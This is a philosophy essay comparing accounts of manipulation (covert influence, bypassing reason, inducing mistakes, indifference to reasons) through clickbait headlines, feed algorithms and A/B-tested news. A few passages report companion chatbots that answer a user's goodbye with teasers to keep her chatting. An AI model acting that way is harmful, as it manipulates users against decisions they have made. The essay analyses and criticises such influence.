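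Klenk also describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who uses Twitter heavily. She believes that its algorithm favours emotional posts, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. Fischer (2022), in *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, makes the same point about personalised advertising and about trolls who try to make people angry, both of which still work even though people know about them. The companion-app users who stayed to scold their chatbot had also clearly noticed that it was trying to keep them.

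Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the influence and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. This fits a car salesman whose customer recognizes his sales tactics, but Mike never tried to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, consider another reply, that open pressure of this kind is coercion. That seems wrong for Janice, who could still get on the plane, and for Marianne, who could close the app.

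Jongepier and Klenk also suggest that a person might know something in one sense and not in another. The nurse could explain over dinner how feeds reward anger and still not have it in mind when the sneer appears. This is true to life, but I doubt it makes the influence covert. Susser and colleagues require that the target could not easily become aware of the influence, and a moment's thought would remind her.

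The nurse thinks of her furious reply as fighting back, but she may still have missed that a system that ranks posts by predicted replies selects for replies like hers. Similarly, the companion-app users had noticed the bait, but perhaps not that they were taking it by responding angrily. If so, some cases that look open at first would still count as manipulation on the covert reading, though Mike's would not.

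Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, an influence stops being manipulation once the target uncovers it. Suppose two readers see the plumber headline and only one realises there is probably nothing behind the wall. The editor did the same thing to both, so it would be odd if that were manipulative towards only one of them. It would also follow that a platform could end manipulation by teaching everyone how its feed works, without changing the feed.

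The objection is weaker if manipulation requires only attempted covertness. Susser and colleagues themselves say that the attempt is central, so they could say that the editor tried to manipulate both readers and succeeded with one. Klenk thinks this concession makes the view much less appealing, because people worry about influence that is actually hidden. The concession seems to me worth making, but it doesn't explain open guilt trips.

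### Emotions as responses to reasons

The political philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this into the view that manipulation brings non-rational influences into deliberation. On this view, the target may think hard and may know that someone is trying to influence her, but the deciding influence is not a reason. Mike's guilt trip could easily count as manipulation in this sense.

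The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a related definition, on which an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The reader responds to each of the six hooks in about a second, with very little reflection. If that lack of reflection is enough to make a hook manipulative, then the food agency manipulated her, and so did the reporter who exposed the theft of the school meals money.

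The same problem arises outside feeds. The encyclopedia argues that much non-rational influence is innocent, and it gives three examples. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give smokers no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. An appeal to the Golden Rule asks someone to imagine being on the receiving end, which often works more through feeling than through fact. People also dress up for job interviews, although a suit is poor evidence of what they are usually like.

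Sunstein's word "sufficiently" leaves some room to answer, because how much reflection is enough could depend on what is at stake. A reader with a minute to spare at lunch may not need much before she opens a story about libraries. However, Klenk objects that this definition relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. Critics and defenders of the library headline disagree about how much an editor should help a reader decide whether an article is worth a minute, and we would have to settle that before applying the definition.

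A different reply is that emotion is often not opposed to reason, although the examples present it that way. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long argued that emotional responses can be rational, as when someone reacts to an injustice with a negative emotion. The reader who is angry at the official is responding to his theft from children. Her fear of the peanut butter is a response to salmonella, and it would probably go away if she saw that her jar had a different batch number. If emotions like these count as part of reason, the recall notice and the theft report do not bypass it.

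But fear can also keep people from properly weighing other reasons. Gorin imagines officials who want more power and frighten the public through a compliant press before they propose a security law. Frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety, and the law passes with little opposition. The parasite headline could have a similar but milder effect if fear makes the reader less likely to notice the word "could".

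Even so, her fear is a reasonable response to what the headline suggests, since she ought to be afraid if a deadly parasite were likely to be in her tap water. The fault lies in the impression of danger, and her fear follows from that impression in the ordinary way. Baited anger is even harder to describe as bypassing reason, because the stranger really was rude. Once we accept that emotions can respond to reasons, we have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, that is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

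### Whether a fast choice is a bypass

A critic might argue that the hook bypassed the reader's reason because she responded so quickly. Psychologists use the name Type I for mental processes that are fast, automatic and hidden from consciousness. The reader taps in about a second, so a Type I process probably produced the tap, and such processes do not involve deliberation.

The argument would also apply to many quick actions that are reasonable. She opens a message from her sister without deliberating, brakes when a child runs into the road and sits in her usual seat on the bus. If her daughter were about to eat from the contaminated jar, she would snatch it away faster than she taps a headline, and with better reason. Klenk argues against Sunstein that people often have good reasons for thoughts, feelings and actions they have not reflected on. A quick response can also draw on years of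 learning, for instance about which newspapers are worth opening.

Some choices do not need a reason. In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave mentions preferring green to blue, which is neither a response to reasons nor irrational. Choosing the library story over one about football may be similar.

Influence may also be manipulative when the target has ample time to reflect. In another of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, which she can think over for as long as she likes. Just before the two months are over, he has to leave the country, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks it plausible that the man was manipulating her all along.

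A critic could argue more narrowly that some hooks work only if the reader responds before she has had time to think. Whether a moment's thought would weaken the hook matters more here than whether the desire fades with time. Curiosity faded overnight in the picture-puzzle experiment, but many innocent desires also fade, such as the desire to know how a football match ended. The plumber headline would probably lose much of its pull if the reader asked herself whether the police were really speechless, whereas the recall notice would lose none if she stopped to read the batch number.

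### The candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin's best-known example in the paper goes further, because the manipulation depends on the targets' reasoning. Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones plausibly manipulated them, but he didn't bypass their reason. His strategy would have failed if they had been unable to draw a conclusion about his values from his quotations and treat it as a reason to vote for him.

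The plumber headline works the same way. The reader infers that because police officers see a lot of strange things, whatever left them speechless must have been extraordinary, and that the article will presumably say what it was. Each step is sensible, and a reader who could not follow the reasoning would scroll past.

One could reply that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning even though he did not bypass it, since they would probably have voted differently if they had known more about him. The same seems true of the plumber and parasite headlines. Gorin answers this with a second candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts popular policies on every other subject, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin judges that she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones, so that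 her voters had good reasons and acted on them. He developed his own view, that manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons, from cases like this one.

I find the Green case less convincing than the Jones case. Green kept quiet about her real priority, and a defender of the subversion view can say that her silence distorted the voters' reasoning. The case of the friend who receives two months of good advice is clearer, because her adviser tells her nothing false and trusting him does her no harm, although he too hides what he is planning.

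Examples like these have led some philosophers to stop talking about a bypass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's recent view that manipulators use a person's rational faculties to make her respond badly to her reasons. This fits the plumber headline much better than a bypass does. But the encyclopedia also raises the question of which reasons count. The reader had a good reason to open the article given what she believed, but not given what it contained. For the nurse, even the facts do not settle the matter, because she had some reason to answer a stranger who had insulted her colleagues and some reason to put the phone down and finish her lunch.

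## Whether it works by inducing a mistake

A reader who opens the plumber story has reasoned sensibly from a false belief that the headline gave her. So perhaps a hook is manipulative, whatever route it takes, when it leaves people with something faulty, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Trickery Account. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that tricks people into faulty beliefs. Other kinds trick them into faulty desires, emotions or patterns of attention.

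### Norms for beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gave the account its best-known form. He starts from eight examples, including a swindler who poses as a police officer, an adult who sulks until a friend gives in, and Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. Several involve no lie, but he thinks that in all of them someone tries to lead another person astray. He pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulative action as an attempt to move a lever away from its ideal. Since few of us have ideal beliefs or emotions to begin with, he adds in a footnote that the manipulator tries to make someone fall further short of the ideal.

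The ideal settings come from norms. Beliefs should be true. A person should attend to all the true beliefs relevant to her situation and to no others, so a manipulator can distract her with true but irrelevant facts or leave out a fact that matters. She should most want to do what she judges she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance.

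The last of these norms is the least obvious, and Noggle illustrates it with a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off. Jack brings this up because he knows she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. Everything he tells her may be true, and she may have good reason to worry about her job, but the worry has no bearing on which family they should visit.

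On this account, the direction of an influence matters, not its method. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves is not manipulating the listener. *Reflections on Cohen on Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) applies this to shock tactics. If people are indifferent to something important, a shocking presentation that makes them care corrects a mistake, and it is not manipulation as long as it does not induce another one. The food agency can therefore print "SALMONELLA" in red capitals without manipulating readers. This is a clear advantage over the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which doesn't easily distinguish the recall notice from the parasite headline.

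The agency would lose this defence if it overstated the risk to get more people to check their cupboards. Noggle describes a similar case on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, where engineers painted lines across the road and spaced them closer together before a curve. Drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they brake. He counts this as manipulation because the impression of speed is false, but he thinks it is plainly justified because it has probably saved lives.

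### Applying the norms

The plumber headline breaks the norm for belief, since the reader comes to believe that police officers saw something astonishing. It also fits the philosopher Claudia Mills's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator offers someone bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. The speechless officers look like a good reason to open the article, but an editor who has read it knows they are not.

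Mills's definition works less well when nobody is offering reasons. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill gives the example of a seller who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will incline visitors to make an offer. The seller doesn't present the smell as a reason to buy, but Barnhill still calls this manipulation because a pleasant smell on the day of a visit is a poor motive for buying a house.

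The parasite headline may contain no false sentence, but it breaks the norm for emotion. The reader's fear would be appropriate for a common infection, though this one infects only a handful of people a year. The editor has also left out the figure that would have calmed her. Noggle treats such deliberate omissions as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention that most of the money it raises goes on overheads and large salaries.

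It is harder to say whether baited anger involves a mistake. The stranger was rude, so some anger is appropriate, and any mistake would have to be in how strong the anger is or how much attention it takes up. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry about it when only regret is called for. The nurse's fury at one sneer from someone she will never meet may also be more than the sneer deserves. But people who agree about every fact could disagree about that, and Noggle says that reasonable people often disagree about whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance.

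As for attention, the nurse opened the app to see whether a friend had replied and spent her lunch composing an answer to a stranger. This resembles what Jack does to Jill, but Jill had a decision to make, so we can say what was relevant to it. The nurse was only scrolling, and it isn't clear what "the situation at hand" was. The report about the stolen school meals money would have interrupted her just as much. To distinguish that report from the sneer, we have to say that the theft deserves her attention in its own right, perhaps because she can vote or complain, and that the sneer does not. That seems correct, but it is a judgment about importance, and Noggle concedes that there is no procedure for making such judgments.

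### Whether the library headline breaks a norm

The library headline is true and the article delivers what it promises, so any mistake the editor induced must concern the reader's curiosity or attention.

Noggle lists no norm for curiosity, but it would be easy to add one that people should be curious about a question in proportion to what the answer is worth to them. A curiosity gap can easily produce a mismatch, because on Loewenstein's theory the urge doesn't vary with the answer's worth. The urge to learn the name of the branch might be excessive in someone who moved away from the city ten years ago and has never missed it, but for someone who lives there, the answer is probably worth a minute.

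A critic could instead point out that the headline left out the word "Eastfield". The reader would have known more, and sooner, if the editor had included it. But she would have known less if the editor had printed nothing, since she had no idea that any library was closing. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, restates Noggle's view as the comparative claim that a manipulator makes someone's attitudes conform less closely to the ideal than they otherwise would. Whether the library headline qualifies depends on whether it is compared with a headline that included "Eastfield" or with no headline at all.

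A better test is whether the omission leaves the person with a false belief. The donor doesn't know that anything is missing from the charity's appeal and thinks her money is going to the cause. The reader of the library headline knows exactly what the editor has left out, so at lunch the headline doesn't seem to break any of the norms. If we instead compared every headline with the clearest one the editor could have written, nearly all of them would count as manipulating somebody. Comparing them with silence would be too lenient on the charity, since a donor who has heard a misleading appeal may know more about the cause than one who has heard nothing.

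### Barnhill's condition about self-interest

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells a president that approving torture and invading a country will help him win re-election, and the president goes ahead. The adviser has encouraged the president's excessive self-interest, so Noggle's account would count this as manipulation. Yet the adviser seems only to have given him information and advice. By contrast, the guilt trip that made Janice cancel her holiday pushed her self-interest too low, and we do call that manipulation.

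Manipulation can leave a person better off. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has manipulated him, even though he benefits. Barnhill therefore drops her first idea, that manipulation makes people act against their own interests. In her final version, a manipulator makes someone fall short of an ideal in a way that typically isn't in that person's self-interest, or probably isn't on this occasion.

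The parasite headline meets this condition, though a publisher might argue that fear for one's health is self-interested and that too much caution usually does people less harm than too little. That may be true of fear about food hygiene or icy roads, but the reader's town has never had a case of the parasite, so the fear can only upset her or lead her to buy a water filter she doesn't need. Baited anger meets the condition more easily, because losing one's temper in public is rarely good for anyone.

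Barnhill would also rather not call simple lying manipulation, though she admits that readers may find this exclusion ad hoc. If the editor knew that the article mentions no police, the plumber headline's mention of them is a lie. But the headline also insinuates that the find was extraordinary, and insinuation is one of the standard techniques of Iago in *Othello*, Noggle's recurring example of a manipulator.

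### Pressure and weakness

Nagging, sulking and peer pressure don't obviously leave people with a false belief or an unfitting emotion. A parent who buys a child a phone to end the nagging may see the situation accurately. One response is to say that manipulation comes in two kinds, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first proposed that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that supposedly leaves the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

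His main example, which Barnhill retells, involves no deception. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife sets out to seduce him. He says she has no interest in sex tonight and only wants to keep him at home. She agrees at once and keeps trying to seduce him.

Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait that makes someone likely to fall short of an ideal in a way that typically isn't in her self-interest. She calls a trait a contextual weakness if it normally does a person no harm but is a liability in her present situation. The habit of looking for a pattern in confusing information is usually useful, but a politician can exploit it by overwhelming an audience with acronyms and then offering a single alarming chart as the explanation. Curiosity usually serves people well too, but it is probably a contextual weakness when they are in bed with a phone.

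Resistance can also wear down. Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose self-control is exhausted may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. The argument here only requires that someone who has scrolled past nine headlines is more likely to tap the tenth than she was to tap the first, not that willpower is a resource that gets used up. If so, the editor of the tenth headline benefits from the other nine without having planned it, and single-step optimisation could exploit the reader's tiredness without representing it as tiredness.

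Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) proposes that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against her own judgment of what is best. On this view, akrasia is a mistake, just as a false belief is, so all manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends this Mistake Account at book length and uses it to explain why manipulation is presumptively wrong. The manipulator gets a person to make a mistake, which is bad for her.

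### A tap at midnight

Suppose the reader sees the library headline at midnight instead of at lunch. She has just judged that it would be best to put the phone down and sleep, but she taps anyway. The headline doesn't mislead her about anything, so if it induced a mistake, the mistake was akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what is best.

For that to be the case, she must still hold the judgment as she taps, and that judgment must be about what is best overall, not just that sleep would be nice. She must also be aware that tapping goes against it. She must tap on purpose and be able to stop, since otherwise she is acting under a compulsion. For the library headline to have manipulated her, it must also be what made her desire stronger than her judgment, which it wasn't if she would have opened whatever came next.

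People who give in to temptation often fail to meet these conditions. The reader may think "it's only a minute, and I'd like to know", and so decide that tapping is best. Richard Holton holds that temptation often works by shifting people's judgment in this way. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) explains that, on Holton's view, the point of a resolution is to block such shifts. Fossey's *Illusions of Value* discusses a related view, on which a strong desire leads someone to weigh her reasons in a way she would otherwise see is incorrect. While the desire lasts, she thinks she is acting for the best reason.

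Her decision may also have been too vague to break. *How Temptation Works* (2024) argues that people can give in without revising a decision or even questioning it, because decisions don't always settle exactly what keeping them requires. "I should stop now" leaves open whether one more minute is allowed. The reader could tap thirty times and still be awake at one o'clock without any single tap having gone against her judgment.

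Some philosophers doubt that anyone meets the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Socrates and R. M. Hare both held that nobody can do one thing while judging, in the fullest sense, that she ought to do another. Levy, in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, calls it mysterious how a person could intentionally act against her judgment when she believes she can follow it.

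This matters less to the Mistake Account than it may seem. If the teaser made the reader overestimate how much she wanted to know, and her judgment shifted for that reason, it induced a faulty judgment, a kind of mistake the Trickery Account already covers. She has made no mistake only if she changed her mind for a good enough reason, for example because she has no work tomorrow, takes her children to one of the nine libraries, and would lie awake wondering. The Mistake Account therefore doesn't have to settle whether akrasia is common, or even possible, but it does have to separate good changes of mind from bad ones, even though the tap looks the same in either case.

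### Offering a temptation and strengthening it

Even if the reader's tap was a mistake, the editor may only have put something tempting in front of her, as a bakery does with anyone on a diet.

Barnhill contrasts her open house example with a bakery, where the baker puts fresh cookies by an open window so that the smell will bring people in. She says this isn't manipulation because, barring special circumstances, the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies. A diet could well be a special circumstance. If a passer-by has judged that she shouldn't have any cookies, the smell may produce the conflict between desire and judgment that Noggle calls temptation.

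He counts tempting someone as manipulative because the tempter is trying to produce that conflict. The baker probably isn't. She wants customers, most passers-by have no reason to refuse a cookie, and she would be just as happy if no dieters passed her shop. Satan chooses someone who is fasting and tries to make him break the fast. Satan adds very little, since Christ was already hungry and able to make the bread. So a tempter doesn't have to create a desire, and may only need to bring it to mind at the right moment.

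Offering a temptation therefore seems to be manipulation only in some cases. It depends on whether the influencer strengthens the temptation without adding a reason to give in, and whether the aim is to overcome someone's judgment that she should stop. A news app tempts a reader at midnight just by being on her phone. Leaving "Eastfield" out of the headline strengthens the temptation, because it makes her want the article more without making it more worth reading. But the editor wrote the headline for everybody and has no interest in whether a particular reader ought to be asleep, so it still isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 definition.

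The companion apps that answered a goodbye with a teaser are a much clearer case. The user says she is leaving, and the chatbot replies by mentioning a selfie, which gives her something new to be curious about. If a company designed its chatbot to do this, it was trying to weaken her commitment to a decision it knew she had made.

### Whether all pressure works through akrasia

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book, leaves open whether the akrasia claim will prove convincing. One of Noggle's own examples shows why it might not. In his reply to Cohen, he describes people who use gentle peer pressure to get a shy friend to join in at karaoke, and he classes this as manipulation, though trivial and easily justified. The friend may be acting against her judgment. But she may equally have decided that three minutes of embarrassment are worth enduring to avoid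 disappointing everyone. In that case she has correctly weighed the pressure as a real disadvantage of refusing, and she hasn't made a mistake.

Noggle could answer that in this version her friends did not manipulate her, but only gave her an incentive. He says he is willing to revise ordinary usage, and compares this to biologists' discovery that whales are not fish. But then two groups of friends could apply identical pressure, and whether they had manipulated anyone would depend on how the shy person weighed her options.

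Curiosity gaps raise the same difficulty. The editor has made the reader uncomfortably curious and offered to relieve the discomfort in exchange for a minute of her time. If the discomfort is real and relieving it is worth a minute, tapping is sensible, as it may be sensible to buy a teenager a phone to get some peace. Someone who thinks the library headline is manipulative is probably objecting that the editor had no business creating the discomfort. The Mistake Account can't support that objection, because nobody has made a mistake. Its defenders may regard this as the right result, since plenty of good journalism makes people uncomfortable until they read on.

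### Whose norms count

Imagine two editors publish the parasite headline word for word. Ann has seen the figures and wants readers to tap on it. Ben is terrified of parasites and believes everyone should be as frightened as he is. On Noggle's 1996 view, only Ann acts manipulatively, because manipulation depends on the ideals the influencer holds for the person she is influencing.

He gives two arguments for this. Lying works the same way, since a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood hasn't lied. And if manipulation depended on what is true or appropriate, people could manipulate others without knowing it, and there would be little point in telling them not to. He accepts that, on this view, a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anybody, and a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is guilty of something else, possibly worse.

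Werner thinks the consequences are too strange to accept. One of the paper's examples is a racist school principal who talks down to a student because he thinks it ideal for someone from her group to feel fear. By his own standards he is moving her towards the ideal, so on this view he isn't manipulating her. If professional habit one day leads him to treat her with respect, he is moving her away from what he thinks is ideal for her, and that would count as manipulation. More generally, Werner argues that the less someone cares about what is good for others, the harder it becomes to count his behavior as manipulation, when we would expect the opposite.

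Werner also doubts that Noggle's view helps a conscientious person much. Suppose an editor who loves local politics wonders whether the library headline makes readers care too much. She could ask how much she would care in their place, but then she is consulting her own tastes, and if she asks instead how much they would care given all their values, she is no longer using her own ideals. Noggle's view requires her to judge what is ideal for the reader by standards she endorses, but it doesn't tell her how to combine the two perspectives.

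The main alternative, which Jason Hanna adopts, is to use objective norms. On this view, Ben manipulates his readers too, whether or not we blame him for it. Objective norms suit the parasite headline well, because infection figures are public and we can check whether readers' fear matches them. They suit anger less well because, as Noggle said, there may not be an objective standard for every emotion. Werner adds that, on Hanna's view, leading someone towards an attitude could count as manipulation even if both people, after serious reflection, sincerely think the attitude is right.

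In a 2018 paper that Werner discusses, Noggle suggested using a person's own norms to decide whether she is guilty of acting manipulatively, and perhaps objective norms to decide questions of public policy. Werner objects that this leaves two concepts of manipulation with no systematic link between them. The division still seems useful for headlines. Ann's colleagues may want to know whether she is a cynic, but a regulator dealing with ten thousand headlines about parasites can't find out whether each writer is one, and readers are equally frightened either way.

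### The six verdicts

With both standards in view, the account gives these results.

| Case | Mistake induced | By the influencer's norms | By objective norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | None at lunch; perhaps an akratic tap at midnight | Not manipulation, unless the editor aims to stop people from stopping | Not manipulation at lunch; arguable at midnight |
| Empty promise | A false belief about what the article contains | Manipulation, if the editor knew what was in it | Manipulation |
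| True alarm | None | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Inflated alarm | Fear greater than the danger | Manipulation, unless the editor shares the fear | Manipulation |
| Fitting anger | None | Not manipulation, unless the reporter privately thinks the theft too trivial for anger | Not manipulation |
| Baited anger | Too much anger or attention, if either is excessive | Probably not manipulation by anyone | Depends on how much anger and attention the sneer deserves |

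The account works best where a fact settles what the reader should believe or fear. It distinguishes the recall notice from the parasite headline without relying on speed, secrecy or emotion as such, and most people would accept its conclusion about the plumber.

The test works worst for baited anger. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, Noggle says, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have on him. The stranger who posted the sneer may have meant it and thought that nurses' feelings were irrelevant. The company that showed it to the nurse had a predicted probability that she would reply, but quite possibly nobody there had any opinion about how angry she should be. If we judge by the influencer's norms, a manipulator must have such an opinion, whereas on Klenk's rival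 view the company's lack of interest in the question is itself the fault.

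## Whether disregard for a person's reasons is enough

The company that showed the nurse the sneer may never have asked whether she had any reason to reply. Some philosophers think this kind of disregard makes an influence manipulative. They care more about how someone chose the influence than about whether the person influenced made a mistake.

### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills defined manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A manipulator offers whatever reason will move the other person, whether or not it supports the conclusion, and a bad reason may work as well as a good one, or better.

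In the conference draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin replies that a good reason may also work better than a bad one. Someone who cares only about what works will then use the good reason and have nothing to disguise. In one of Gorin's examples, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he has just had a worrying performance review and wants her to like him. He would have said the same if he had thought her work incompetent.

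Gorin defined manipulation in 2018 as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Someone arguing honestly who notices halfway through that a premise is false will normally stop, even if the listener is already nodding. Carlos would have carried on. When the target of such influence ends up doing what she has good reason to do, Gorin calls it a matter of "normative luck".

Influence can fail to track a person's reasons even when the manipulator means well. A doctor who frames the odds to steer a patient towards the best treatment cares whether the patient has good reason to choose it, but she picks her wording only because it works. Carlos doesn't care whether people have good reason to do what he wants, and other manipulators know that people don't.

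### Indifference to what the method reveals

Klenk's view is close to Gorin's but concerns only the method. Under Klenk's 2021 definition, a person acts manipulatively if she aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons he may have for it. Klenk writes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a method reveals reasons if it helps a person act on his reasons because he recognises them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion.

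Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Similarly, a manipulator need not want to mislead anyone. Klenk at first called such influence "careless", but later preferred "indifferent" because many manipulators plan carefully.

This helps with baited anger, which we could not judge under the Mistake Account without first deciding how angry the nurse should be. Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents. Their anger is reasonable, but their protests put off undecided voters, which helps him. He seems to have manipulated his opponents without making them feel anything inappropriate. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the nurse's fury was excessive. The ranking system selected the sneer because she would probably reply, without taking into account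 whether she had a reason to.

The view also demands less than one that requires us to care whether the outcome is reasonable for the other person. Klenk argues that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past it.

Renzo's view that manipulators work through a person's rational faculties requires more than indifference to her reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the manipulator must intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Since the manipulator's plan depends on her deliberating, it turns her agency against itself. Renzo thinks this explains why manipulation wrongs people. Kant held that we must not treat a person's humanity merely as a means, and a manipulator uses the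 person's capacity to choose her own ends.

### Ten headlines and one winner

Suppose a publisher writes ten headlines for the library story, shows each to a random tenth of the first readers, and gives everyone else the one with the most clicks. The publisher looks only at the click counts. The winner might be "Eastfield library to close in March", which is accurate and gives people who use that branch a reason to read on, or "City to shut its libraries in March", which is false because eight of the nine will stay open.

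If the false headline wins, Gorin and Klenk can both call the publisher's conduct manipulative, because the publisher chose the headline by clicks and would have kept it regardless of what it told readers. For Mills and Renzo, the answer depends on what the editor knew and intended. An editor who sees that the headline is false, and keeps it because readers will worry about their own branch, manipulates them on all four accounts, because she offers them a reason she knows is bad and wants them to respond to it. An editor who lets the software publish the winner without reading it is careless with the truth, but she lacks the knowledge Mills requires and the intention Renzo requires.

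If the accurate headline wins, the accounts disagree about whether the publisher manipulated the reader. Mills's definition implies that it did not, since it offered a good reason undisguised, even though her picture of levers describes the publisher's attitude exactly. On Renzo's account it did not either, because a reader who uses the Eastfield branch and opens the article is responding well to a reason she has. On Gorin's view it did, and the reader got the accurate headline only by luck, since the same procedure would have given her the false one if that had won a few more clicks.

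On Klenk's account, the publisher acted manipulatively, although Klenk's test may clear it if taken literally. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. If the Eastfield headline won because it told people something they needed to know, a version without that information would have lost, and the publisher would have dropped it. But Klenk also says that someone who values reasons as a tool can still be a manipulator, because what ultimately moves them is that the tool works. So we should apply the test to a headline that revealed nothing and won anyway, which the publisher would have kept.

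It does not follow that the reader was manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk treats whether someone was manipulated as a separate question, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. The injustice can be minor, and the resulting belief can be true. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how Iago brought him to believe it. But the reader of the Eastfield headline would struggle to name a complaint. The publisher was willing to mislead her, but it didn't, and its willingness doesn't explain why she tapped.

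A publisher could also remove misleading headlines before the test and let clicks decide among the rest. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, asks whether the aim of revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice. Here that aim determines only which headlines are eligible, and Klenk's wording leaves open whether that is enough. Gorin's comparison with honest argument suggests that it is, at least if the publisher would withdraw a winning headline that turned out to be false.

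### Whether indifference convicts too much

Critics of the indifference view can object that it counts many harmless people as manipulators. A baker who tries two window displays and keeps the one that sells more bread has chosen by effect alone. So has a chess club that reprints whichever poster brought in the most members. The view can even count the recall notice as manipulation. Suppose the food agency tests two versions and keeps the one that gets more jars returned. On this view, the staff manipulated people if they cared only about meeting a target for returned jars, but not if they chose the notice because it made the danger clear, even though the notice and the salmonella risk are the same in both cases.

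Klenk accepts that many ordinary economic exchanges are manipulative on this view, since sellers rarely try to reveal buyers' reasons to them. But Klenk replies that "manipulative" is not a criticism, so we need a separate theory of when such influence is wrong. Klenk suggests that it is wrong in settings whose norms call for persuasion. Lovers often manipulate each other without doing wrong, and parents may manipulate small children but owe them more explanation as they grow up.

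This reply is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation much less useful to a critic of clickbait. If she shows that a publisher was indifferent to readers' reasons, she has shown only that it resembles the baker. She still has to argue that news publishers owe their readers something that bakers don't owe passers-by. That is plausible, because people rely on headlines to decide what is worth their time, and many never read further. But this is an argument about journalism, and it would be about as strong without the claim of manipulation.

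The reply also departs from ordinary speech. Most people would take "you manipulated your customers" as an accusation, and the baker would be entitled to resent it. Klenk concedes that avoiding an overly broad classification remains a key challenge, at least for generative AI systems.

### When nobody intends the effect

Most of the accounts so far require an intention of some kind. Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Renzo all include one in their definitions, and Gorin's manipulator deliberately fails to track reasons. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it.

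Klenk now replaces intention with function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and that function explains the design even if no employee ever intended it. YouTube's "watch next" feature likewise has the function of keeping people watching, and the aim of revealing reasons does not help explain its suggestions.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, agrees that intention is the obstacle but draws a different conclusion. Algorithmic curation is manipulation in the standard sense only if somebody has the manipulative intention, and Graff considers whether that could be the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled statements are poor evidence of them. Individual employees may not have foreseen the effect. The idea that an algorithm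 has intentions is too controversial to support a case for regulation.

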